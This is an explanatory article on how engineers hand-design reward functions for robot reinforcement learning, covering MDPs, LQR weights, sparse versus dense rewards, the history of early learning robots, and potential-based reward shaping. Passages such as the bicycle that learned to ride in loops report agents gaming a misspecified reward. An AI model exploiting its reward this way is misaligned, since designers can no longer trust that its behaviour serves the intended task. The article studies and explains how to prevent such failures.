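# Specifying reward functions by hand in robot reinforcement learning: what is designed and what is learned

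## What people design and what the robot learns

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to higher totals. Researchers have used it to get robots to push boxes, fit pegs into holes, fly a helicopter and return table tennis balls. It is attractive because nobody has to write out the movement. The designer supplies what Kober, Bagnell and Peters call "a scalar objective function" in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, and the robot searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

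Before any learning starts, engineers normally decide what the robot senses, which commands it can issue and how to compute its score. The formula for the score is the reward function, which defines the robot's objective. People have usually written it by hand, and it is harder to get right than it looks. The Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of the problem, shows where the reward function fits into the problem and what depends on it.

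### One arm and one cup

Suppose a robot arm has to move its hand to a cup on a table. Time is divided into short steps, and at each step the arm's computer issues one command.

The state, *s*, describes the arm and its surroundings well enough to predict what happens next. Here it would contain the joint angles, the joint velocities and the position of the cup. "Markov" means that, given the present state and command, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. A single camera image is usually not a state, because it does not show how fast the arm is moving. The observation, *o*, is what the policy actually receives from the sensors. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, notes that engineers often combine a short history of observations and actions into an approximate state, with no guarantee that it is sufficient.

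An action, *a*, is a command the policy can issue at one step, such as a torque for each motor or a small displacement of the hand. The transition probabilities, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), give the chance that the arm ends up in state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. They are probabilities because friction, noise and unmodelled contact make the outcome of the same command vary.

The reward, *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), is the number assigned to each step. The return, *G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, is the discounted sum of rewards over time. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, while a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight when γ = 0.9.

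The policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the rule for choosing actions. In theory it maps states to probabilities of actions, but on a robot it is usually a neural network that maps observations to actions. The value function, *V*(*s*), is the average return the arm would collect from state *s* onwards if it followed a given policy. Learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected return.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the reward "part of the model, not a fact of nature". The designer can specify what matters to the learner only through *r*. If the formula omits that the cup should stay upright, a policy that knocks it over on arrival can be optimal.

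### Who supplies each part

| Component | In the cup task | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, *o* | Joint readings, camera image or estimated cup position | Engineers choose the sensors and the processing |
| Action, *a* | Motor torques, target joint angles or hand displacements | Engineers choose the commands and their limits |
| Transition probabilities, *P* | How the arm and cup respond to a command | The physical world, a simulator that engineers write, or a model that the robot learns from data |
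| Start states and episode length | Where the arm and cup begin, and when a trial ends | Engineers |
| Reward function, *r* | The score for each step | Engineers, usually by hand; in some projects a program infers it from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning) or a trained reward model outputs it |
| Discount factor, γ | How much a later success counts | Engineers |
| Policy, π | The rule from observations to commands | The robot learns it; engineers choose the form of the network |
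| Value function, *V* | Expected return from each state | The algorithm estimates it, in methods that use one |
| Task metric | Did the hand reach the cup? | The people who want the task done |

The robot always learns the policy, which is what makes the project reinforcement learning. The source of the transitions varies most from one project to the next. A robot arm that practises on a real table needs no written model because the table and the motors supply the transitions, while one that practises in a simulator depends on physics code that somebody wrote.

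Descriptions of published algorithms tend to leave out the other items in the table. Vuong (2021), in *Machine Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, observes that papers usually present algorithms without assumptions about the environment, whereas people working on robot projects take some expertise for granted, for example a low-level controller that turns a desired torque into an electrical signal. Lee warns that arbitrary choices of observations, actions and rewards do not generally produce a useful policy.

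Two recent projects show how specific these choices are. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), a soft robot tilts a platform to balance a puck. Its policy receives nine numbers: the puck's position and velocity in two directions, the platform's three angles, and the target point's two coordinates. The policy outputs a roll command and a pitch command, and the engineers average each command with the previous one to smooth the motion. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) describes an arm that reaches for a target among obstacles. The designers had its policy command hand movements in spatial coordinates rather than joint movements. Goals and obstacles already have spatial coordinates, and robots now come with software that calculates the joint angles, so the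 policy should transfer more easily to a different arm. Experiments from 2017 onwards compare such choices directly.

### Learning with and without a model

If a program has both the transition probabilities and the reward function, it can work out a good policy without moving the arm at all. One method, value iteration, starts from a guess at *V* and repeatedly replaces it, for every state, by the best achievable value of

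*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′),

averaged over the possible next states. Methods that use a transition model in this way are model-based. Engineers may have written the model, or the robot may have fitted it to its own data.

Model-free methods learn from the transitions that actually occurred, so they don't need to average over possible next states. Temporal-difference learning, for instance, updates its estimate *V*(*s*) after each step by moving it a little towards *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state just reached. Other model-free methods skip the value function and adjust the policy's parameters to raise the measured return.

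Trials on a physical robot are slow and expensive, and somebody often has to reset the scene, which favours using a model to learn more from each trial. But Kober and colleagues warn that small errors in a model can accumulate over many steps and lead to quite different behaviour. Lee adds that an optimiser may favour actions that exploit an error in the model. An optimiser can exploit an error in the reward in the same way.

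Researchers now often train policies in simulators that run many copies of a robot in parallel, with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update changes the policy. This algorithm is model-free because it uses the simulator only as a source of trials. The label can mislead, since the simulator is itself a transition model.

### Optimal control, where engineers write the model and the cost

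Optimal control, an older branch of engineering, addresses nearly the same problem, but engineers write down the transition model as well as the objective. A computer then calculates the policy from them, without trial and error. Control theorists write *x* for the state and *u* for the action, and they minimise a cost rather than maximise a reward, but the two differ only in sign.

The best-known case is the linear quadratic regulator. Its model is linear, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ, and its cost at each step is quadratic:

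*c*(*x*, *u*) = *x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*.

The matrix *Q* sets how heavily errors in the state are penalized, and *R* sets how heavily effort is penalized. The University of Washington lecture notes *LQR* work through the example of a motor balancing a pendulum upright. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the action is the motor's torque, and the matrices *A* and *B* come from the equation of motion, simplified for small angles. The method starts at the last time step and works backwards. At the last step the best torque is zero, because effort is penalized and can no longer improve anything. At every earlier step the best torque is a matrix of fixed numbers multiplied by the state, so the policy is a short formula.

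Engineers must still choose *Q* and *R*, and the policy follows from that choice. In a one-dimensional example from Lee, the command sets how fast the error *x* changes, *q* weights squared error and *r* weights squared effort. Over an unlimited horizon the best command is −√(*q*/*r*) · *x*, so quadrupling *q* doubles the strength of the correction. A control course from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) teaches Bryson's rule, a rule of thumb for starting values that divides each squared quantity by the square of its largest acceptable value. If a hand may stray by at most 2 cm and a motor may deliver at most 5 newton-metres, the weights are 1/0.02² = 2,500 and 1/5² = 0.04. An error at its limit then receives the same penalty as a torque at its limit.

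A quadratic cost can also be wrong and still have an optimal solution. Lee gives an example with two state variables, one of which grows exponentially if left alone, and a cost that penalizes only the other. If the initial error is only in the growing variable, the controller can do nothing and incur zero cost, which is optimal for the stated cost but useless, because that variable grows without bound.

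Reinforcement learning removes the need for a known model, but engineers generally still write the objective by hand. In Lee's example of a mobile robot approaching a docking station, the reward is the negative of a weighted sum of squared position error, squared velocity and squared acceleration command. That sum is the regulator's cost function. Reinforcement learning does not require a quadratic reward, so designers can also add bonuses that appear suddenly, conditions and as many terms as they like.

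### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the arm is 1 when the hand reaches the cup and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, which the robot earns only when it achieves the task. It matches the task metric, the measure of success that the designer cares about. But an untrained arm moves more or less at random and may never reach the cup. If every attempt earns 0, the algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from a wild swing.

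A dense reward, such as a penalty on the remaining distance to the cup, changes on most time steps and so gives the robot frequent guidance. Reward shaping adds rewards for partial progress to speed up learning. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but ad hoc shaping may change it.

A common pattern for a reaching task combines a distance penalty, an effort penalty and a success bonus:

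*r* = −*w*₁ × distance − *w*₂ × effort + (10 if the hand is at the cup).

Suppose the hand starts 40 cm from the cup. We measure distance in units of 10 cm, so the hand starts at a distance of 4. Effort is the square of the distance moved in a step. An episode ends when the hand reaches the cup or after four steps. With *w*₁ = 1 and γ = 0.9, we compare an arm that moves 20 cm per step with one that moves 10 cm.

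| | Fast reach | Slow reach |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left after each step | 2, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Effort at each step | 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Rewards when *w*₂ = 0.1 | −2.4, 9.6 | −3.1, −2.1, −1.1, 9.9 |
| Return when *w*₂ = 0.1 | **6.24** | 1.34 |
| Rewards when *w*₂ = 2 | −10, 2 | −5, −4, −3, 8 |
| Return when *w*₂ = 2 | −8.20 | **−5.20** |

With the low effort weight, the fast reach has a return of −2.4 + 0.9 × 9.6 = 6.24, well above that of the slow reach. With the high weight, the slow reach has the higher return, even though the arm, the cup and the two movements have not changed. The order switches at an effort weight of about 1.28, which is not obvious from the formula.

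At a weight of 5 the result is worse, because staying still earns a higher return than either reach, even though the formula still contains a bonus of 10 for reaching the cup. An arm that never moves collects −4 at each of the four steps, for a return of −13.76, while the slow reach now returns −15.52 and the fast one −31.

The slow reach also illustrates a value function. With *w*₂ = 0.1, being 10 cm from the cup has a value of 9.9 under the slow policy, because only one reward remains. At 20 cm the value is −1.1 + 0.9 × 9.9 = 7.81, at 30 cm it is 4.93, and at 40 cm it is 1.34, the return for the whole reach. Each value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Value iteration and temporal-difference learning use this relation to build long-term estimates from single steps.

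Changing the discount factor alone can reverse which reach scores higher. With an effort weight of 1.1, the fast reach scores higher at γ = 0.9 (−1.36 against −2.10), and the slow reach scores higher at γ = 1 (−0.4 against −0.8). The discount factor also matters under the sparse reward, because without discounting both arms earn 1 and finishing sooner earns nothing extra. Kober and colleagues say that designers have to tune γ by hand, and that too low a value can make even the optimal controller unstable. In practice, γ is like the reward weights, a number that a person sets to define the task.

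Real reward functions look much like the toy one. The soft robot's reward has terms for position, velocity and action, with weights of 250, 24 and 50. The position term multiplies each error by 5 before squaring it, so the effective weight on squared position error is 6,250. The obstacle-avoiding arm's reward has terms for progress towards the goal, obstacles and effort, but the designers set the weight of the effort penalty to zero and limited the size of the commands by clipping them instead. Designers can often choose between discouraging a behaviour in the reward and ruling it out in the action space.

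### What to achieve and how to achieve it

Sutton and Barto, whose textbook is the standard introduction to reinforcement learning, advise that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". For example, a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game, so the reward should be only for winning. The distance penalty on the arm carries the same danger. If a box stands between the hand and the cup, pressing against the box may bring the hand closest to the cup in straight-line distance. Going around the box would first increase that distance, and a learner that has not yet found the bonus on the far side receives only the growing penalty.

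Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, quote Sutton and Barto's advice and remark that practice seldom follows it. Their main reason is that a reward that encodes only the task metric is often sparse, and sparse rewards can be hard to learn from. The problem is worse on a physical robot, where every fruitless trial takes time and wears the hardware. Kober and colleagues therefore consider rewards that lead quickly to success a necessity in robotics, and call the shaping involved "a substantial manual contribution". Booth and colleagues also point out that Sutton and Barto depart from their own rule in one example, where they add a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration.

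Even if sparse rewards were easy to learn from, the line between what the robot should achieve and how it should achieve it would not always be clear. The distance penalty is plainly guidance, since nobody wants the hand to be near the target except as a step towards reaching it. The effort penalty could be either. A designer who adds it to calm a jerky policy is prescribing how the robot moves, whereas one who pays for electricity and worn gears wants low effort as a result. In the second case the task has two goals, and the designer must decide how much effort a quicker reach is worth. Sutton and Barto's advice does not settle that trade-off, and most people could not specify it in advance.

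Designers guess the numbers in a reward function, train a policy, watch what it does and adjust them. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error. Lee recommends tracking the success rate and each reward term separately during training, because a wrong sign or a badly scaled weight can produce a high return even when the robot fails the task.

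## 1990 to 1997: the first learning robots

OBELIX, a wheeled robot at IBM, learned to push boxes within 2,000 steps. Its sensors could produce about 262,000 combinations of readings, so it could not encounter most of them, let alone try every action in each. Mahadevan and Connell described the robot in 1991, and the 1992 journal version, *Automatic programming of behavior based robots using reinforcement learning*, added data from a simulator. Mahadevan and Connell made learning possible by designing nearly everything else. Other researchers had already worked on even smaller problems. In 1990, for example, Kaelbling trained a robot to move towards a bright light using a state of only four bits.

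### OBELIX and its three behaviours

OBELIX was a round base 12 inches across, linked by radio to a workstation that did the computing. It had eight sonar units, four facing forwards and two on each side. Mahadevan and Connell kept only two bits from each unit, one for an object 9 to 18 inches away and one for an object 18 to 30 inches away. An infrared detector turned on a bit called BUMP when something was right against the front of the robot. The last of the 18 bits, STUCK, turned on when the current in the drive motor passed a fixed threshold. The robot had five actions: going forward, and turning left or right by 22 or 45 degrees.

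Mahadevan and Connell also divided the task into three behaviours and wrote a reward for each.

| Behaviour | When it may take control | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a box | Always | +3 for going forward and detecting something 9 to 18 inches ahead | −1 if nothing is there |
| Push a box | During contact with a box, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for going forward and staying in contact | −3 for losing contact |
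| Get unwedged | While the robot is stalled, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for being able to go forward again | −3 for remaining stalled |

Getting unwedged always took priority over pushing the box, which always took priority over finding it. This scheme came from the subsumption architecture, a way of building robots from layers of simple behaviours. The pushing behaviour stayed on for five extra steps after the robot lost the box. Without them, it would have switched off immediately and could never have learned to recover.

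What remained for the robot to learn was which of the five actions to take within each behaviour. It used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that Watkins introduced in 1989. The method keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it makes the correction

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + β[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

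where the maximum is over the next action *a*′, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Suppose that all the estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end of a ten-step sequence. The first success changes the estimate for the tenth step alone. The next success can change the ninth, and the robot has to repeat the sequence about ten times before the estimate for the first step moves at all. Mahadevan and Connell, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, blame infrequent rewards for slow learning. Giving each behaviour its own simple reward function meant that rewards came more often and had fewer steps to travel back.

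The robot also had to treat similar states alike, and people decided what counted as similar. In one version of the program, Mahadevan and Connell merged neighbouring sonar bits until nine bits remained. The program then added up the bits that differed between two states, weighting BUMP and STUCK by 5, the nearer sonar range by 2 and the other bits by 1. States that differed by 2 or less shared their updates, so two states could still share updates if they differed in one sonar bit, but not if they differed in BUMP. Another version grouped states by statistical clustering, which had several thresholds to tune by hand.

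By the end of training, the learned behaviours performed about as well as a controller that Mahadevan and Connell had written by hand, and sometimes better. They clearly beat random actions at finding boxes but did worse than the hand-written controller. Random actions did well at getting unwedged, because a robot that moves at random soon frees itself.

Mahadevan and Connell also trained an undivided learner, their original approach. It received a reward of 1 for each step spent pushing a box and 0 otherwise. With clustering, it pushed a box for 35 of the 2,000 steps, compared with 72 for the robot with three behaviours. With the weighted differences, the undivided learner pushed a box for 27 steps and the robot with three behaviours for 65.

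This result counts somewhat against the advice to reward only what one wants achieved. The undivided learner was rewarded for almost the same thing the comparison measured, yet it did less than half as much pushing as the divided robot. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra rewards from that of the priority order and the rules for switching between behaviours, which the divided robot also had. Even the divided robot spent under 4% of its time pushing, which Mahadevan and Connell attributed partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes by sonar. The same difficulty affected the reward for finding boxes, because a wall a foot ahead could turn on the same bits as a box.

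### Matarić's progress estimators

In 1990 Maes and Brooks gave a six-legged robot ready-made behaviours and let it learn how to coordinate them for walking. Matarić's MIT doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), also used ready-made behaviours, but with up to four robots that collected pucks in one small arena and got in each other's way.

Each robot could already wander safely, move away from other robots, go home and rest. Matarić also programmed three reflexes: grasping a puck, dropping it at home and avoiding obstacles. A robot that had to learn to avoid obstacles by hitting them could have been damaged. The state consisted of four yes-or-no conditions: whether the robot was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was "night", a rest period set by an internal clock. The robot had to learn which of the four behaviours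 suited each of the 16 combinations of conditions, so its policy fitted in a table of 64 numbers.

Robots that earned a reward only for dropping a puck in the home region learned at most a third of the correct policy in 15 minutes. The events before a delivery depended heavily on what the other robots were doing, so a robot learned little from having the reward passed back along the sequence. It could also learn the wrong thing. If it happened to enter the home region while avoiding an obstacle, it received credit for the avoidance. The robots could learn only the few choices that the reward followed immediately and reliably.

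Matarić first tried rewarding more events. A robot received a positive reward for grasping a puck, dropping it at home or waking up at home, and a negative one for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else. This helped, but between events a robot could still persist with a useless behaviour for a long time.

Matarić added two progress estimators, hand-written functions that measure a robot's progress towards a particular goal while a behaviour is running. The first started when the robot grasped a puck. It gave a reward for moving nearer to home, a penalty for moving away and nothing for staying at the same distance. The second started when another robot came near, and gave a reward if the distance between them grew and a penalty if it didn't. When a robot made no progress for long enough, the program stopped the current behaviour and chose another, so the estimators guided exploration as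 well as supplying rewards.

Matarić ran 20 trials of 15 minutes with each set of rewards.

| Rewards | Learning rule | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a puck | Q-learning | At most 1/3 |
| Five events | Sum of past rewards | At least 1/2, and about 60% on average |
| Five events and two progress estimators | Sum of past rewards | At least 2/3 |

The change of learning rule may explain part of the improvement from one reward to five rewarded events. The further gain from the progress estimators is clearer evidence of the reward's effect because the learning rule stayed the same, though it includes the benefit of stopping unproductive behaviours early. Matarić had derived the "correct" policy by hand from earlier experiments and tested it against alternatives, so the percentages measure how closely the robots reproduced their designer's solution, not how many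 pucks they delivered.

The simpler learning rule added up the rewards that each behaviour had received under each condition. It had no term for future rewards, so the hand-written functions had to give the right behaviour a high score immediately. They mostly did, and in an example table from one robot the correct behaviour ranks first in 15 of the 16 conditions. The exception is when the robot is carrying a puck by day, away from home, with another robot nearby. In that condition, wandering scored 100 and going home, the correct behaviour, scored 95, probably because wandering also takes a robot away from its neighbour, which one of the estimators rewarded.

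Matarić tried different weights on the events and the two estimators, but learning became neither faster nor more stable. Her thesis explains that this was because the subgoals were independent of one another. Weights matter much more when the terms conflict, as speed and effort do for the arm reaching for a cup. The robots quickly learned what to do with a puck, even though radio delays often made their estimates of their own positions wrong. They took longer to learn to find pucks, which no progress estimator covered.

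### A program as the trainer

Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti, working in Milan, took the idea of frequent rewards further. They wrote a separate "reinforcement program" to train the robot by rewarding or punishing it at every step. They called this robot shaping, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work with animals. Skinner found that to train a rat to push a lever, he had to reward any movement towards the lever, as Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recall in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*.

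The robots learned with a classifier system, a collection of if–then rules, each with a numerical strength. When rules conflict, the stronger one usually wins. According to Shalizi's *Crawling Towards the Light*, a 1999 review of Dorigo and Colombetti's book, a reward strengthens the rules that caused the latest action, and part of the change passes back to the rules that had activated them. A genetic algorithm then produces new rules from the strong ones.

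Suppose a robot should chase a light but run for shelter when it hears a loud noise. Dorigo and Colombetti could train this as one behaviour, or train chasing and hiding separately and then train a coordinator to choose between them. Separate training is faster because the chasing module can ignore noise and the hiding module can ignore light, so each has far fewer possible rules to search. In *Robot shaping* (1994), they report the best results when both the robot's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour. The method also worked with imperfect hardware. *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse* (Dorigo, 1995) describes a small robot that learned to approach a light despite noise and deliberate damage.

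Frequent rewards meant the robot did not have to work out which of many past actions had led to a later success, but they gave the designer more to get right. Shalizi points out that training modules separately requires the trainer to know something about how the robot produces its behaviour. Rewards for a single module are often easy to write, but those for a coordinator are harder because a series of choices that each look right must also produce the right overall behaviour. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) later experimented with combining a trainer's immediate rewards with the usual delayed reward in Q-learning.

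Dorigo and Colombetti were unusually clear that the trainer itself could be wrong. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a slightly later paper they wrote with Urzelai and Floreano in Lausanne, calls the reinforcement program a high-level specification of the desired behaviour. If a trained robot does not do what its designers required, they write, either it has failed to learn what it was taught or "it has not been taught the right thing". Researchers now call the second possibility reward misspecification. Their own system shows why it can be hard to notice. A module resumed learning when its performance fell below a threshold, such as 90% positive signals, but those signals came from the reinforcement program, so a module that had perfectly learned the wrong behaviour from that program would have stayed above the threshold.

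### Schaal's pole, with the reward given

Human knowledge can also enter through the transition model. In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal (1997) studied what a learner with a reward fixed in advance could gain from watching somebody balance a pole. In the simulated version, where the pole stands on a moving cart, the objective was a quadratic cost like the linear quadratic regulator's, with weights of 12 on the squared angle of the pole, 1.25 on the squared position of the cart and 0.01 on the squared force.

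A harder simulated task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. When Schaal trained the initial policy on data from five successful attempts, the learner could pump the pendulum upwards straight away, but it took as long to learn to balance the pendulum as a learner that started without the data. Fitting a transition model to the same data did not speed up ordinary value-function learning either. But when the program ran five practice trials in the model after every real trial, the learner needed only two or three real trials.

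Schaal then moved to a human-sized robot arm with two cameras, which tracked coloured marks on a pole while a person balanced it for 30 seconds. The person's policy was hard to copy, because people balance a pole partly by using information that cameras can't see. The physics of the pole is the same whoever holds it. If θ is the pole's angle from the vertical, *u* the horizontal acceleration of the hand, *l* the length of the pole and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, then the angular acceleration is

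θ″ = (*g* sin θ − *u* cos θ) / *l*.

Cameras can measure the motion of both the hand and the pole, so the robot could learn this relation from the demonstration and calculate a policy from the learned model. The robot took 10 to 20 trials to balance the pole reliably for more than a minute without a demonstration, but only one trial with a demonstration. This result held for many poles and for demonstrations from various people in the laboratory.

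A single trial was enough partly because Schaal already had a model of the arm that converted hand accelerations into motor commands, and a predictive filter that compensated for a delay of about 120 milliseconds in the vision system. The arm did not follow its commands exactly, and a model that used the commanded accelerations proved unreliable, so Schaal used accelerations measured by the cameras. The robot learned how a pole moves from the demonstration, but the hand-written cost function specified the goal of keeping it upright. Later researchers learned models of much more complicated dynamics, and some also inferred the reward from demonstrations.

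### Rewards as a place for engineers' knowledge

Most of these researchers saw the reward function as a convenient way to build in what they knew about a task. Mahadevan and Connell thought a reward function was often much easier to write than an explicit program, and Urzelai and colleagues thought a score was easier to produce than the step-by-step corrections that supervised learning needs. Matarić acknowledged that a reward function "implicitly encodes domain knowledge and thus biases what the agent can learn", but thought that a robot in a noisy world could not learn at all from a minimal reward.

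They had some evidence for this view. OBELIX pushed boxes more, and Matarić's robots learned a more accurate policy, when their rewards were more detailed, and neither result was measured simply by total reward. But the tasks were small, and the built-in reflexes, priorities and switching rules left the robots few ways to earn reward without doing the job. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a simulated cyclist from 1998 that had more freedom. It earned rewards for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect them indefinitely.

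## 1998 to 2003: guidance rewards that change the task

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to learn both to balance a simulated bicycle and to ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a temporal-difference method similar to Q-learning that also passes each correction back to earlier steps. A reward for arriving would have been very sparse, so they added one for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not penalize riding away from it, and the program learned to ride in circles.

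The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and Randløv and Alstrøm realised that their reward function caused this. The bicycle earned reward on the half of each circle where it headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the half where it headed away.

### The loop in numbers

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the ride to five positions in a row, the last of which is the goal. Each step costs 1, except that the step into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each of the earlier steps in the right direction. A step towards the goal then earns 2, and a step away still costs 1. Two steps towards the goal and two steps back earn

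2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2,

and the bicycle is back where it started, ready to go round again. Under the original reward the same loop costs 4.

Without discounting, riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. An agent that loops instead earns as much after 53 loops, and every further loop adds more, so no policy that ever reaches the goal is optimal.

A discount factor can hide this fault. At γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal returns about 103 and looping forever returns about 52, so the best policy still goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the straight ride returns about 106 and the endless loop about 500. Raising γ for an unrelated reason could therefore make a working reward function fail. Lowering the bonus below 2 would also remove the incentive to loop, but only because the penalty for each step here is exactly 1. In a real task, the safe size of the bonus would depend on every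 other term in the reward.

### Rewarding a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer writes a potential function, Φ(*s*), which gives each state a number for how promising it is. The added reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

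*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

the discounted change in potential, and the robot trains on *r* + *F*. The potential works like altitude on a hillside. Climbing earns reward and descending costs reward, so (leaving discounting aside) a walk that ends where it began gains nothing. Matarić's progress estimator for going home, which penalized moving away as well as rewarding approach, already came close to this.

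In Klassen's example, the four positions before the goal have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. If the goal has a potential of 0, the rewards without discounting are as follows.

| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for progress | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards the goal | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Step away from the goal | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Final step into the goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Loop of two steps towards and two away | −4 | 2 | −4 |
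| Straight ride from the first position | 97 | 106 | 97 |

The agent still earns 2 for each early step in the right direction, but it loses those rewards if it turns round, and also when it arrives. The loop and the straight ride therefore both end with exactly their original totals.

### Why the best policies stay the same

The proof that this works for any potential takes a few lines. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) now stand for the true value of an action, which Q-learning only estimates. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

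*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. Subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(*s*′) inside the average. Since Φ(*s*′) does not depend on the next action, it can move inside the maximum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[*r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) + γ max (*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′))].

Now write *Q*ᶠ(*s*, *a*) for *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). The equation becomes

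*Q*ᶠ(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + *F* + γ max *Q*ᶠ(*s*′, *a*′)],

which is the Bellman equation for the task with the added reward. So *Q*ᶠ gives the true action values in that task. In any one state, they differ from the original values by the same amount, Φ(*s*), for every action. The action with the highest value is therefore the same in both tasks, and so are the optimal policies.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a shorter argument that adds up the shaping rewards along a whole sequence of states. Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the robot arrives in a state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. After discounting, these cancel, and over *T* steps the total is

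γᵀΦ(*s*ᵀ) − Φ(*s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the first state and *s*ᵀ the last. If γ is below 1, the potential is bounded and the task never ends, the first term shrinks to nothing. Every policy's return then changes by −Φ(*s*₀), which no policy can influence. This preserves the whole ranking of policies and the gaps between them, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the shaping is equally close to optimal without it. That matters in practice because trained policies are rarely exactly optimal.

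A loop can still collect shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the misreading that it never does. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still in a state with a potential of −10 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. Over unlimited time, the discounted total is 10, the same as for every other policy that starts in that state.

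### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward cannot be written as a discounted change in potential, then for some choice of transition probabilities and original reward, adding it makes a suboptimal policy optimal. A designer who knows nothing about how the world responds to actions therefore has to use a potential to guarantee that the added reward won't do this.

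A bonus without the potential form can still be harmless in a particular task, as the plain bonus of 3 was for the bicycle at γ = 0.99. Engineers also usually know something about the transitions, for instance that a robot's hand cannot jump across a table. Jenner and colleagues asked whether such partial knowledge would make other additions safe. They represented it as a graph of the possible transitions, with the probabilities left open. They found that the potential form remained the only safe one as long as different actions could lead to any two possible next states. Knowing that a maze has no shortcuts through its walls is therefore not enough to justify a different form. Bahrpeyma describes more recent methods that allow other forms by imposing extra conditions, or by using the learner's value estimates to correct the bonus during training.

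Ng and colleagues' result lets a designer add guidance to a robot's reward, in the form of a change in potential, without changing the best policy. The designer still has to decide which terms are only guidance, because many are supposed to change the best policy. An effort penalty, for example, may be part of the goal, and it isn't a change in potential because it depends on the action.

### The same as a different starting guess

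Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simple explanation of what a potential does to a learner. Take two Q-learning programs that go through the same experience. The first receives the shaping reward and starts with estimates *Q*₀(*s*, *a*). The second receives only the original reward, but starts with *Q*₀(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*). The first program's first correction is in proportion to

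*r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) + γ max *Q*₀(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*₀(*s*, *a*),

and the second program's is in proportion to

*r* + γ max [*Q*₀(*s*′, *a*′) + Φ(*s*′)] − [*Q*₀(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*)].

These are equal, so both programs change their estimates by the same amount and the two tables still differ by Φ(*s*). The same reasoning applies to every later correction. Because the difference is the same for all actions in a state, programs that choose by comparing actions, including those that usually take the highest-rated action and occasionally a random one, will behave identically.

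For Q-learning with a table of estimates, the designer's potential is a first guess at the values, which experience gradually overwrites. A poor guess cannot change which policy is best, but it can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora points to earlier results on tasks where a learner has to find a goal. If the estimates start below their true values, the time needed to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and actions always have the same effect, the time grows only polynomially, because the learner keeps trying new actions.

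Wiewiora concluded that a designer using a table of values should initialize it with the potential rather than add a shaping reward. Robots with continuous joint angles have no such table, so a shaping reward may still be the easier way to supply the potential. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the two methods are also equivalent for neural networks.

### Choosing a potential

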